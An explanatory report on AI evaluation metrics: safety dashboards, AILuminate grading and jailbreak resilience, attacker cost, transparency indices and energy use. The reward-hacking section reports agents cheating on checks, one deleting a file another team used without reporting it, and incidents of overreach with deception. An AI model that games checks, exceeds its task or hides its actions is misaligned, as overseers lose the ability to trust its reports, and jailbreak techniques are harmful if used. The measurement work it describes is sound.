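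Their software rewrites each item by changing the wording, switching between formal and casual language, turning a request into a question, or asking the model to reconsider its answer. It also places the request in a longer workplace scenario with invented documents and pressure to finish a task. The score excludes the original wording because models may have seen it in training.

Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores indicate greater safety. Users can see the average over all versions or a worst-case score, which, as in HELM, counts only the lowest result for each item.

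| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.7 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B look almost equally safe on average, but Llama has many more items on which at least one version gets a bad answer. That matters if an attacker can keep rewording a request. Some of the drop from the average to the worst-case score arises because a single bad answer fails the whole item. A model that fails each of five versions 10% of the time, independently, would average 90 but have a worst-case score of about 59 (0.9⁵ × 100).

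The dashboard also lets users combine safety with general capability, using a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = safety^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w

With w at 0.5, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets √(80 × (100 − 50)) = 63. A less capable model with 60 for safety and 20 for capability gets √(60 × (100 − 20)) = 69, so it ranks as less risky although it behaves worse. Including capability is sensible, since a model that agrees to help with an attack is less dangerous if its help is useless. But the capability score comes from a general intelligence index, which may be a poor guide to skill in cyberattacks or biology. Emmerson and colleagues describe the safety score as a measure of propensity, so the dashboard does little to fill the gaps in testing dangerous capabilities.

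Rewriting an item can also change what it tests. A human reviewer judged that 83% of 96 sampled rewrites preserved the original harm, but only 67% of the rewrites about manipulation did. In a survey of 21 users, 20 reported understanding what the score represents, but only 10 reported understanding what it does not represent.

### Measuring how agents behave

Propensities matter more when a model acts as an agent, because an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. One measurable propensity is reward hacking, which means passing an automatic check by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The security company Gray Swan measures this in one of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The metric is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

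*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
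| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance, but small differences may not mean much. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. The average can also hide how cheating is spread across scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as one that cheats occasionally in all of them. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check for this. The company pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a potential conflict of interest.

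Cheating is hard to count because somebody has to recognise it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but it covers only the planted loopholes.

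An agent's cheating rate also depends on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. A company that runs agents in teams therefore can't assume they will cheat at the rate measured for agents working alone.

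Records of real incidents can reveal behaviour that test designers did not anticipate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). In 25 of them, the agent did both. The cases cannot show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without one or how many incidents went unnoticed.

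## AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful output and resistance to attack

Bench-2-CoP found only 17 questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability in six popular benchmarks. AILuminate has 2,000 prompts on such weapons and high-yield explosives, but these prompts measure propensity (whether a chatbot agrees to help), not capability.

MLCommons, a non-profit association that grew out of a project to measure the speed of AI systems, released AILuminate in December 2024. Until then, evaluators had many safety tests but no common one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

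According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the group that developed AILuminate included experts from Google and Microsoft. The benchmark grades models from both companies, so it matters that developers can't see the test in advance.

### How a chatbot gets its grade

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, divide harmful output into twelve hazard categories:

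| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Other harm | Non-violent crimes; hate; defamation; privacy; intellectual property |
| Harmful in some contexts | Sexual content; specialised advice |

A written standard defines which replies are acceptable in each category. A chatbot may explain what money laundering is, for example, but may not help anyone do it.

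The official test has 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each category. Developers can practise on a second set of 12,000, a tenth of which is public. The prompts represent two kinds of user, neither of them an expert attacker. One asks directly for something harmful, and the other knows a little about how chatbots refuse and tries to get around a refusal.

A panel of language models then classifies each reply as acceptable or violating. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on replies labelled by people, and others are general models with special instructions. Using several models reduces the risk that a judge will favour models from its own developer. MLCommons keeps the panel's membership and voting rule secret, because a developer could otherwise use the same panel as a filter and get a perfect grade without having a perfectly safe chatbot. The secrecy also prevents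 outsiders from checking the panel's accuracy.

The grade depends on the share of violating replies and on how it compares with a reference system:

violation rate = violating replies ÷ all replies × 100%

relative score = chatbot's violation rate ÷ reference system's violation rate

MLCommons sets the reference rate at the worse of the results from the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

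| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Violation rate of at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | Relative score of at most 0.5 |
| Good | Relative score between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Relative score from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Relative score of 3 or more |

If the reference rate is 4%, a chatbot with 240 violating replies out of 12,000 has a rate of 2% and a relative score of 0.5, which is Very Good. If better small models later bring the reference rate down to 1.5%, the same chatbot will score 1.33 and get only a Good. Violation rates are therefore the better measure for comparing chatbots from different years.

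A grade of "Good" means roughly as safe as a well-trained small model, which may not be very safe. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* applies the same grades to a related test and puts the boundaries between them at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%. These boundaries imply a reference rate of about 15.4%, and a system could break the rules in more than one reply in five and still be graded Good.

The overall grade also treats all hazards as equally serious. A chatbot with 120 violating replies has a violation rate of 1% whether those replies are spread over all twelve categories or all concern weapons. In the second case, it gives a violating reply to 12% of the weapons prompts. AILuminate also grades each category separately, and those grades will be more useful to most buyers than the overall one.

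### Errors by the evaluator

Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by the panel the largest source of error in the grades. Each model on the panel estimates the probability p that a reply is safe. MLCommons measures how undecided the model is by calculating the entropy of that estimate:

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is about 0.06 at p = 0.99 and 0.67 at p = 0.60, close to its maximum of 0.69. MLCommons can make the panel stricter by setting a threshold on H, for example by counting a "safe" verdict as a violation when H is above the threshold. It has tuned the panel to miss as few violations as possible, so the panel wrongly flags many acceptable replies.

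Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right to argue that this does little damage to the grades because the reference system has the same error. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 2% and the reference rate is 4%, and the panel catches every violation but also flags 5% of acceptable replies. The measured rates are then 6.9% and 8.8%, so the relative score rises from 0.5 to 0.78 and the grade falls from Very Good to Good. False flags pull every relative score towards 1, which makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

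These errors could also make the top grade unattainable. If the panel wrongly flagged even 1% of acceptable replies, a flawless chatbot would have a measured violation rate of 1%, ten times the limit for Excellent. MLCommons reports that no system has earned that grade. But blunt refusals are probably easy to classify correctly, so a chatbot that refused everything might still earn it.

AILuminate has no harmless prompts, so it can't identify a chatbot that refuses harmless requests too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index, launched in December, that combines four public tests with a new adversarial one to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

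### How this differs from a toxicity score

Older tests of harmful output mostly measure toxicity. A classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or threatening, and the evaluator reports the average or the share of texts above some limit. This is cheap and works on any text, but it measures the tone of a reply more than its consequences. AILuminate's standard often leads to a different verdict:

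| Reply | Likely toxicity score | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, practical help with fraud | Low | Violating |
| Crude insult aimed at a profession | High | Acceptable |
| Investment advice with no disclaimer | Low | Violating |
| Wrong medical advice with a disclaimer | Low | Acceptable |

The last row shows a weakness in AILuminate. Its evaluators check specialised advice for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so a chatbot could get a good grade in this category while giving dangerous medical advice. The insult counts as acceptable because the hate category covers only attacks on sensitive personal characteristics.

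Even two toxicity tests can give the same model very different scores. Mistral-7B had a nearly perfect toxicity score in COMPL-AI, but Stanford HAI reports that it scored only 0.39 out of 1 for avoiding toxicity in the comparison by Cecchini and colleagues, where the best model scored 0.98. Stanford HAI interprets that score as the likelihood of refusing toxic prompts, which is different from using polite language.

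### From safety to security

Safety here means avoiding harmful output in ordinary use, while security means resisting attempts to misuse or hijack the system. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between expected and adversarial conditions.

Harmful output and resistance to attack overlap in AILuminate, since many of its "ordinary" users have bad intentions. If a model has a violation rate of 5% on the benchmark, the share of everyday conversations with a violation is therefore surely much lower, because most people ask chatbots about harmless things.

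The benchmark by Goel and colleagues tests only jailbreaks, in which the user attacks the system. Security also covers other prompt injections, where the hostile instructions can come from a document or web page that the system reads, and the user may be the victim. Goel and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection.

It gives each system a set of harmful requests, first as they are and then combined with publicly known attacks. The same panel judges both sets of replies. The main result is the resilience gap:

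resilience gap = acceptable replies normally (%) − acceptable replies under attack (%)

If 95% of replies are acceptable normally and 75% under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. The attack success rate is 25%, but that includes the 5% of requests that would have drawn unacceptable replies without an attack. The gap excludes these, so it measures only the effect of the attacks.

A buyer needs the score under attack as well as the gap, because a less safe chatbot can have a smaller gap. A chatbot that drops from 60% to 50% under attack has a gap of only 10 points but is less safe than the first chatbot in both conditions. Goel and colleagues suggest that companies set a maximum gap for each hazard before release, as part of managing AI under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

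### Results for 39 systems

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that safety performance fell under attack in all the models tested. This is true of the scores, but not of every grade. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* gives an average score drop of 19.81 points for 39 text systems and 25.27 points for five systems that also accept images. Of the 39 text systems, 29 dropped by one grade, six dropped by two and four kept their grade. None was graded higher than Good under attack.

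The AI Index's summary mentions the good safety grades of "several frontier models" and then the drop under attack, which misleadingly suggests that the same models took both tests. The attack test covered only open-weight models, but the safety grades include a Very Good for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not open-weight. The attack results show that weakness under attack was widespread in October 2025, but a buyer can't use them to choose a model because MLCommons published them without model names.

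The test is also a draft, and MLCommons says the evaluator makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. According to MLCommons, the harmful requests come from AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts, so developers may have trained their models to refuse them. That would raise the scores under normal conditions and could exaggerate the gap between those scores and the scores under attack.

MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026, but in mid-2026 it still listed only the draft. In February 2026, it released a classification of attacks, which MLCommons (2026) describes as "not a Benchmark release". The classification assigns each attack to exactly one category according to how it works, which should help different organisations test comparable sets of attacks. The main safety test has changed little since insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*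 (2025) reported the addition of French.

### Why the number of attempts matters

A low attack success rate may give little protection against a persistent attacker. The chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts, as in capability tests that allow several attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

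The same calculation can be applied to recent models. Gray Swan measures how often an attack gets a model to help with chemical weapons in one attempt. The last two columns extend its results from November 2026 on the assumption of independence:

| Model | One attempt (measured) | Ten attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

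Real attempts are not independent, so assuming that they are can make the estimated chance of success too high or too low. If 5% of attacks always work on a model and the rest never do, repeating one randomly chosen attack ten times still has only a 5% chance of success. But attackers can learn from their failures. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts after each attempt, and their effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could adapt.

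### The attacker's cost

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures a model's security by estimating how many dollars an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak", a reusable attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area. FAR.AI built software that generates attacks automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

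The expected cost depends on the price of testing an attack and on how many attacks work:

expected cost = cost of testing one attack ÷ share of attacks that work

For example, if each attack attempt costs $0.50 and one in 200 works, an attacker should expect to spend $100 to succeed. If no attempt works, the evaluator can give only a minimum for this expected cost.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
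|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was only $24.

The estimated cost of an attack is a better measure of security than the success rate of a single attempt, because it accounts for repeated attempts and shows who could afford an attack. Almost anyone can afford a few hundred dollars. The differences between the models are also so large that, even with moderate errors in the estimates, the two weak models would still rank below the two strong ones.

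The exact figures are less informative. They are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which makes an attack look cheaper than it would be for a beginner. They are also for an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI found that expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten for some models. The three-quarters rule excludes attacks that work on half of all requests, which could still be very dangerous. The figures also cover only the cost of finding an attack. Once somebody publishes one, other people can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it.

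FAR.AI also set a minimum standard based on defences that some developers already use. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), stresses that a model can meet the standard without being secure, but that a model that fails it is clearly behind the best current practice.

### Security beyond the prompt

All these tests attack a model by sending it text or images. As MLCommons notes, a jailbreak requires no access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), its training data or the system's internals. The results therefore reveal nothing about whether a thief could copy the weights or whether an intruder could read customers' conversations. Some of these threats have metrics of their own:

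| Threat | Possible metric | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a model through its public interface | How often the copy gives the same answers as the original | Ordinary access and a budget |
| Theft of the weights | No simple score; an auditor can check who has access and how the company protects it | Access to the company |
| Poisoned training data | How often the planted behaviour appears in tests | Control over the training of a test model |
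| Flaws in servers and software | Severity on the standard 0-to-10 scale (CVSS); time taken to fix them | The company's security records |
| Hijacking of an agent's tools | Share of attacks that lead to a forbidden action | A realistic test environment |

Several of these come from ordinary computer security, which helps explain why a search for LLM metrics could find none for digital security. Most also require the company's cooperation, so outsiders can rarely publish them for commercial models.

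For anyone using agents, the most pressing omission is the risk that an attacker hijacks an agent's tools. The attacker could then make the agent send money or delete files, not just write something harmful as a chatbot would. Cheating rates don't measure this risk because they are based on what agents do when nobody is attacking them.

MLCommons has a separate project for agents. It began with a 2025 meeting of 34 organisations, which MLCommons (2025) asked to imagine launching an agent that could place orders or issue refunds, and to say which tests they would want to see first. The result is a "maturity ladder", which MLCommons applies separately to each task, such as booking flights. It asks whether an agent

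1. can do the task,
2. stays within the task,
3. protects confidential information, follows the user's directions and copes with unusual circumstances,
4. resists attack, and
5. behaves consistently and helpfully.

An agent has to do well enough at one level before MLCommons tests it at the next. This saves money, because there is little point in perfecting a security test for agents that can't do the job. But companies may connect an agent to a payment system before it has passed all the levels. An agent that fails at the second level gets no security score, even though one that strays from its task may be especially easy to hijack.

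## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the measurement of data governance

MLCommons can grade a chatbot's replies without any help from its developer. It could not grade data governance in that way, because this dimension concerns how the developer obtained and managed the training data, long before the chatbot answered its first question. An assessor would want to know about at least six things:

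| Part of data governance | Question |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Which websites, books, datasets and people did the data come from? |
| Rights and consent | Did the developer have permission or another legal basis, and did it respect opt-outs? |
| Filtering | What did the developer remove, and by what rule? |
| Personal data | How much is there, and can people have theirs deleted? |
| Representativeness | Which languages, regions and groups do the data cover? |
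| Traceability | If a source turns out to be bad, which models learned from it? |

Traceability depends on record-keeping. If a court finds that a collection of books was pirated, for example, the developer needs records of which models it trained on that collection.

A model's outputs reveal little about data governance. Even if a model reproduces a whole book in a memorisation test, the result doesn't show whether the developer bought or pirated the book, so outsiders have to inspect the data or rely on what the developer discloses.

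### How the Index scores disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure indicators. A foundation model is roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose AI model. The index assessed 12 of the companies on a model that produces text and the other, Midjourney, on an image generator.

The Index has 34 "upstream" indicators about what goes into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 "downstream" indicators about its use. Twenty of the upstream indicators concern data. Each indicator is worth one point and comes with a definition, notes on how much disclosure is enough, and an example. For example, a developer must name its five largest sources to earn the point for public datasets.

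The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, declined or did not reply, and have no score.

Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Given the average score of about 31 at that stage, this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

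Each company then had a week to respond initially to its scores, and many later contested them by email or in meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19. A company that publishes missing information becomes more transparent, so letting companies improve their scores this way doesn't undermine the index as it would an ordinary test.

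A score of zero can also mean that the researchers overlooked something. For the six companies without their own reports, an AI agent found relevant information on an average of 13 indicators per company where the researchers had missed it. The agent missed information on eight, and people had to check everything it found.

### What the companies disclosed

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and no other company scored above 46. Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each. The top three scores raise the average considerably, and the median was 35.

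The next table shows how much depends on two companies. The right-hand column leaves out IBM and Writer.

| Subject | Average, all 13 | Average, other 11 |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired data | 31% | 22% |
| Properties of the data, such as size and languages | 15% | 5% |
| Computing power, including energy | 26% | 12% |
| Usage data | 25% | 13% |
| Impact, such as who uses the model | 29% | 18% |

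By contrast, the average was 69% for acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model. These policies also help protect the company. Disclosing details of the training data could help someone sue it, and Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage such disclosure. Google gave another reason, saying that these details could help attackers poison the data.

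Eight companies scored zero on the properties of their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals. Nine companies named the provider of their computing power, but only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used for the final training run.

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely a company's own choice. IBM's score shows that full disclosure is possible, but the choice was probably easier for IBM because it sells mainly to businesses, which have reason to ask where a model's data came from, and it reported a total cost of only $10 million for its model. The models thought to have used the most computing power came from the most secretive developers.

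Writer scored 100% on usage data, even though no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. This is probably because a developer can earn the point by saying it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. Writer and IBM both said they lacked information about how their customers use their models. The rule is fair to a company that can't obtain the figures, but it means a company can get a perfect score while the information remains unavailable to the public.

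### Comparing 2025 with earlier years

The fall from 58 to 40.69 exaggerates how much companies changed, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 36 are modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 55 are new. Some of the revised indicators are stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

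The set of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the Index and averaged only 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of roughly 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Seven of the nine scored lower, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others. Some of the gap exists because companies can report information that outsiders could not have found. But the companies that didn't write reports also scored lower on six indicators that depend on public material, such as model weights or a change log, so they are probably less open in general.

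Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the averages. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model.

Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with the EU's new disclosure rules and expected these rules to raise scores in 2026. Stanford CRFM still presents the December 2025 edition of the index as the latest, so their prediction remains untested.

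### Measuring the data directly

If a developer opens its training data, auditors can measure many parts of data governance themselves. In a licence audit, they trace the data to its original sources and check whether each licence allows the use. The result depends on whether they count datasets or text. If 90 of a model's 100 datasets have suitable licences and the other ten supply 60% of the text, the developer has permission for 90% of the datasets but only 40% of the text.

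A duplicate rate is the share of documents that copy another document in the collection. It matters for copyright and privacy because models memorise repeated text more easily. Exact copies are easy to find, but many web pages differ only in a date or a menu. For these, an auditor can break each page into short sequences of words and calculate

similarity = sequences found on both pages ÷ distinct sequences found on either page

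Two pages that share 80 of 100 distinct sequences have a similarity of 0.8. They count as duplicates if the auditor sets the limit at 0.7, but as separate pages at 0.9.

Auditors can estimate the amount of personal data by using software to flag patterns such as email addresses, then having people check a sample of the flagged documents. Suppose the software flags 2,000 of a million documents, and people find personal data in 150 of the 200 they check. The estimate is then 1,500 documents per million. This is probably too low, because the software would miss personal data that fits no pattern, such as a sentence about a named person's illness. The auditors would also have to read some documents that the software did not flag.

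Contamination is the presence of test questions in the training data, which can let a model score well by remembering the answers. An auditor can search the data for long word sequences from each question. Suppose 150 of 1,000 questions turn up, and the model answers 95% of these and 77% of the others correctly:

overall score = 0.15 × 95% + 0.85 × 77% = 79.7%

The 77% is probably a better guide to how the model will handle new questions. But the search would miss paraphrased or translated questions, and the copied questions might simply be easier. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed this overlap, so buyers can't tell how much it inflates published benchmark results.

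Such audits are rarely possible, even when a model's weights can be downloaded, because the weights don't show what data the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the "data recipe" that a standard definition of open source requires.

### The EU's public summary of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if the model is open source. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain:

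| Type of data | What the developer must disclose | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link | Exactly which documents it used |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for text, images or other media | Who granted them |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Often the source |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Most of the smaller sites |
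| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | How much, and from whom |
| Synthetic data | Which models on the market generated it | How much |

Small companies have to list fewer domains. Developers also describe the languages in the data, how they handle copyright opt-outs and what they do about illegal content. They report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another.

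A newspaper that finds its domain on the list knows that the developer used its content, but it can't rule out use if its domain is missing, because the list covers only the largest sources. The European Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly but does not check whether the developer used particular works.

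The European Commission's *General FAQ* is too optimistic about private data when it promises rightsholders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets". The template requires only a general description of most private datasets and even less about licensed ones.

### What the published summaries contain

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) develops 242 metrics for grading these summaries. An evaluator gives each item 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies that score by a weight for the item's importance. The evaluator leaves out items that do not apply. One set of scores measures transparency, such as whether the information is clear and complete, and the other measures how useful the summary is to someone who wants to exercise their rights.

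In January 2026 they found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as an EU summary.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The totals do not match the method Blankvoort and colleagues describe, averaging the scores for the sections of each document. That method would give Bielik 83% for usefulness and SmolLM3 70%, which reverses their order. Apertus would still come first and Phi-4 last.

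Many more summaries appeared before the AI Office could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026, but their quality was lower. The AI Accountability Lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, graded 38 documents in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab found no developer that listed the specific websites it had scraped. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. Knowing the version would at least let site owners check whether the archive contained their pages.

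OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, has the same gaps. It names Common Crawl with no version or link. The template asks for domain names, and would require 100,000 of them if OpenAI had scraped a million domains, but the summary gives kinds of site instead, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services.

The section on user data is also easy to misread. OpenAI ticked "No" for data from interactions with the AI model but "Yes" for data from its other products, which it said include ChatGPT. It may have taken "the AI model" to mean GPT-6 Astra itself, which had not yet been released. A ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used data from ChatGPT.

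Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office can fine a developer for an inadequate summary, so the gaps may shrink.

### Whether disclosure says anything about quality

Neither the Index nor the grades for EU summaries measure how good the data are. A developer that fully disclosed using pirated books, removing no personal data and covering only English could earn every point for those disclosures. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that transparency mandates won't produce accountability as long as the practices, standards and reasons behind the datasets stay hidden. For example, a list of domains doesn't show why the developer chose them or what it filtered out.

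The usual argument for disclosure is that outsiders can't check data they know nothing about. Disclosure also gives people information they can act on. For example, a site owner who knows a crawler's name can block it.

This reply is convincing only for disclosures specific enough to check. Outsiders can search a dataset for personal data or test questions if they know its name and version, but not if the developer says only "publicly available data". The Index rejects vague answers, but it gives one point for stating the size of the data and the same for giving a third party direct access to it, which is far more useful to an auditor. IBM was the only company to earn both the point for access and the point for describing its data well enough for others to reproduce it.

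Even IBM's score applies only to Granite 3.3, the model the researchers assessed. The AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for a newer IBM model, Granite 4.1 Vision, which its *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker lists as needing one.

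## Energy, carbon and water as measures of environmental cost

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers points for disclosing their energy use, but few earn them. The calculation itself is simple for a developer that knows which chips it used, for how long and where:

energy (kWh) = chips × average power per chip (kW) × hours × overhead factor

carbon (kg) = energy (kWh) × grid emissions (kg per kWh)

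The overhead factor is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A factor of 1.2 means cooling and power distribution add 20% to the equipment's energy use. "Carbon" here includes other greenhouse gases, converted into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 720 hours (30 days) on 1,000 chips that draw 0.7 kW each. The overhead factor is 1.2, and the local grid emits 0.4 kg per kWh:

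1,000 × 0.7 × 720 × 1.2 = 604,800 kWh

604,800 × 0.4 = 241,920 kg, or about 242 tonnes

Guldimann and colleagues adopted these formulas for COMPL-AI, where a developer enters the inputs on a form. Liang and colleagues had used them earlier in HELM. If a developer had not published its own totals, they assumed an overhead factor of 1.1, and they used average US grid emissions if the location was also unknown. They expected the results to be only of the right order of magnitude.

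Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) uses a similar calculation to estimate energy use of 2,638 MWh and emissions of 1,015 tonnes. It assumes the same emissions per unit of electricity for every model it compares, as if all had been trained in one data centre. This makes the comparison fairer, but 1,015 tonnes is therefore not an estimate of what Meta actually emitted.

An overhead factor of 1.1 is optimistic for many data centres. *Made in Hungary* (2026), which estimates the footprint of Hungarian language models, cites a European average of 1.6. In the example above, a factor of 1.6 would raise the energy from 554,400 to 806,400 kWh.

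The formula also leaves out the rest of the server if the power figure covers only the AI chips. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) multiply chip energy by 1.74 to include processors, memory and networking before applying the overhead factor. That would bring the example to about 1.05 million kWh and 421 tonnes.

### Choices that change the answer

Most developers that report a training footprint count only the final training run. Morrison and colleagues counted everything that went into Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI:

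| Part of the work | Carbon (tonnes) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 | 15% |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2,757 | 65% |
| Generating training data | 675 | 16% |
| Making the hardware | 172 | 4% |
| **Total** | **4,251** | |

Reporting only the final runs for Olmo 3 would have disclosed less than a sixth of the total. Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading commercial models, but Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final runs make up only 10–23% of research computing costs at three major AI companies.

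One study found that the last stages of training used 17 times as much energy for the larger reasoning model as for the ordinary chat version. Most of that energy went into generating long practice answers.

Using a model can eventually produce more emissions than training it. If each answer takes 0.25 Wh on the same grid as in the example, it emits 0.1 g, so 2.42 billion answers would equal the 242 tonnes from training. A service with 10 million answers a day would reach that total in about eight months.

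The energy reported for one answer depends on which machines the evaluator counts. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the rest of the server 0.06 Wh, idle machines kept ready for sudden demand 0.02 Wh, and data-centre overhead 0.02 Wh.

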